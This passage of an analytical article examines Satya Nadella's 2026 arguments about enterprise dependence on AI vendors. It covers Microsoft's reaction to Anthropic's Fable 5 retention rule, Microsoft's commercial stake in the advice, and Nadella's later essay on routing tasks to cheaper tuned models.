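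Microsoft had its own doubts, and limited its employees' use of Fable 5 the day after the launch. Meanwhile, it was offering the model to customers through Foundry and as a preview in Copilot, even though Anthropic's rule also covered Azure. Selling a product that doesn't suit your own needs isn't dishonest as long as buyers know the terms, and Microsoft has more sensitive code to protect than many of its customers do. But a customer deciding whether to send its own code to Fable 5 would surely have wanted to know that Microsoft had hesitated.

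For several years, Microsoft also stated in its documentation that it might keep prompts and answers from OpenAI's models on Azure for up to 30 days to look for abuse, although approved customers could get an exemption. Anthropic's rule was stricter because it had no exemption.

Within three months, Anthropic announced a plan to change the requirement. The 30-day retention period would stay, but customers would hold the records on their own servers or with a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although CX Today reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. The change had not taken effect when Anthropic announced it, and the old rule still applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

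The new arrangement would resolve most of Microsoft's objection, because Microsoft could store its own employees' records. It is unclear whether Microsoft then lifted the limit or had already relaxed it. Nadella's question to the Copilot engineers on July 15 suggests that at least some people at the company were using Fable 5 by then.

The change also brings Anthropic closer to the "trust boundary" in Nadella's essay, which nothing should cross without the company's consent. Nadella did not necessarily cause the change, since many businesses had complained. CX Today also mentions that OpenAI was about to launch a powerful model, which gave Anthropic another reason to make customers happier. The change may reduce safety, because records held by an attacker are of little use unless Anthropic can still examine them and trust that they are complete.

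### What Microsoft stands to gain

Nadella was advising companies on how to deal with AI suppliers while running Microsoft, which invests in those suppliers, resells their models, buys from them and competes with them.

| Microsoft's position | Likely effect if companies follow his advice |
|---|---|
| Investor in OpenAI and Anthropic | A loss, if customers spend less on the two companies' models |
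| Reseller of their models through Foundry | Small, if customers switch between models but stay on Foundry |
| Buyer of Claude for Copilot Cowork and other products | A gain, because a buyer with alternatives can bargain for a lower price |
| Developer of its own MAI models | A gain, because more customers would consider a cheaper model |
| Seller of cloud computing, training tools and orchestration software | A large gain, because customers would need all three |

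Nolan pointed out that Microsoft sells the kind of private environment and orchestration layer that Nadella recommends, and called him "a bit self-serving". The Next Web said Microsoft had helped build the trap by funding OpenAI and designing Copilot to reach deep into a company's emails, files and chats. It added that about half of the data chiefs in one 2024 survey had paused or restricted Copilot out of the same fear. But their concern was largely that Copilot might show employees files they weren't supposed to see, which is a different problem from a seller learning a customer's secrets.

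Nadella had described the commercial plan openly before he wrote either essay. After the Build conference in June, he told Stratechery how Microsoft wanted to position itself. *微软CEO深度访谈*, 卜's Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he wanted a shared system in which every customer could have its own "hill-climbing machine", his term for AI that keeps improving towards a goal. In the July essay, he used the same phrase to describe the reward for following his five priorities.

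He also said in the interview that a large cloud company can't rely on a single AI developer as its main customer, because the leading developers will eventually build their own hardware. Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, but Nadella evidently didn't expect such business to last forever. This makes the loss in the table's first row easier to accept. Microsoft might give up some of its return on OpenAI and Anthropic in exchange for customers who are less likely to leave.

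Nadella's advice can be good even though Microsoft stands to gain from it. Singh's essay *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger* calls the analysis sound but suggests that buyers ask which parts still hold "when the messenger changes". This is a useful test, and some of the five priorities do better on it than others.

Nadella's advice to write private evals easily holds up even allowing for Microsoft's commercial interest. Such evals cost little and work with any supplier's models, and a customer might use them to find that Microsoft's models aren't good enough. His advice to keep records of corrections and to be able to switch models holds up too. The recommendation to train models inside a tenant boundary holds up less well, because it pushes customers towards a large cloud provider whether or not they need a model of their own.

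Nadella's question about choice is whether a company could continue if someone took away one of its models. He doesn't ask whether it could continue without its cloud provider, although a company that keeps its data, evals, tuned models and orchestration software on Azure would find Azure much harder to replace than Claude. Following his advice could leave a company less dependent on Anthropic and more dependent on Microsoft. A company could avoid this by storing its evals and records in formats that work elsewhere, which is consistent with what Nadella says, though he doesn't stress it.

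Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, had made a similar complaint on CNBC in early July. He said businesses were privately "livid" with their AI vendors, which he thought were extracting the businesses' knowledge while overcharging them for tokens. In his essay, Nadella quotes Karp as saying that customers want to "own the means of production". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, agreed with Karp and called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly.

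Karp's agreement is weak evidence, because Palantir also sells software that lets companies use any model without exposing their data. Customers' choices are better evidence. Regulated firms avoided Fable 5 because of the retention rule, even though it was the best model available. Nolan also reports that models with downloadable weights made up 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway of Vercel, a web hosting company. A business can run such a model without sending its developer any data, though many of Vercel's customers may just have wanted a lower bill.

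### From July to December 2026

Nadella kept repeating the argument. On Microsoft's earnings call at the end of July, he said that a firm needs its own "learning machine" and that models should be "an input, not some extraction of the knowledge of the enterprise" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). He predicted that customers would increasingly choose vendors who could prove they weren't using company knowledge to benefit themselves.

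Microsoft kept using Claude. *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) relays The Information's account of how Microsoft came to use Anthropic's models. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, which he says was "heresy" at the time. By October 2026 he was running Office and Copilot, and the software was sending each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

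Microsoft's mix of models follows Nadella's advice on choice and cost, and it coincided with good sales. Open Magazine's *Microsoft's AI strategy* reported in October that Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats, up from more than 20 million in April. The mix may have helped, but we can't tell how much from seat numbers.

The two companies were also competing more directly. Constantin (2026), in *'AI-first product building is unforgiving', says Satya Nadella*, reported in November that Claude Code had caught Microsoft off guard. Nadella said that IDEs, the programs in which developers traditionally write code, had faded within six months of Claude Code's arrival. Microsoft makes two of the most popular IDEs. Anthropic has moved into office work as well. Holmes, in *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*, wrote that Anthropic's latest push had rattled Microsoft's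 investors, but that Microsoft's internal figures on people using Claude inside Office apps looked less threatening so far. Microsoft has more reason than anyone to interpret those figures favorably.

This rivalry gives Nadella a reason to worry about suppliers who become competitors, but it doesn't support his account of how that happens. Anthropic didn't need Microsoft's secrets to build a better coding tool, since it could do so with a better model and a good product idea.

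On November 17 Microsoft announced new models for coding and cybersecurity, and Nadella presented the company as a complete supplier of infrastructure for business AI, according to Webindia123's *Parlay tech advances into real outcomes* (2026). Claessens (2026) reported in *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient* that Microsoft was content to be six months behind its rivals if its models cost a fraction as much.

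In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay published on December 6, Nadella (2026) argued that companies should ask how much intelligence a task is worth, because many routine tasks gain almost nothing from a stronger model. His main example is a system that Unilever, the consumer goods company, built with Microsoft to process trade claims. The team started with a leading model, created a benchmark, and collected claims data and records of the system's work. It then tuned models with downloadable weights until they did about as well as the leading model on that benchmark, at much lower cost.

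In this example, the five priorities work more or less as Nadella described them in July. It is encouraging but limited. He gives no figures, and the team tested its models on a benchmark it built itself. Processing claims is also a narrow task that changes slowly, so it suits a small specialised model unusually well. Nadella doesn't say whether the team trained on the leading model's answers, a practice that a distillation clause might restrict.

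In the December essay, Nadella also sounded more sympathetic to the reasons for Fable 5's safeguards. He wrote that nobody yet understands how to make models more powerful while keeping them safe, and that this matters more as they enter "dual-use domains" such as hacking and biology. He called the argument over how fast to proceed "the right debate to have". He did not mention Fable or withdraw what he had told the Copilot engineers in July. Anthropic did not respond when the July remarks became public. Its later changes to the safeguards and the retention rule addressed complaints that many other customers had made.

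The kind of system Nadella now recommends resembles the fallback he complained about, because its users will often get an answer from a weaker model without asking for one, as Fable 5 users do after a block. He wants software to choose a model for each request in milliseconds and send routine work to smaller models. He says of himself, "The last time I picked a model was never." His software would do this to save money, while Anthropic's classifiers are meant to prevent harm. His system is also supposed to reserve the strongest model for the hardest requests, whereas Fable 5 may withdraw it from a difficult security or biology problem when the user needs it most.
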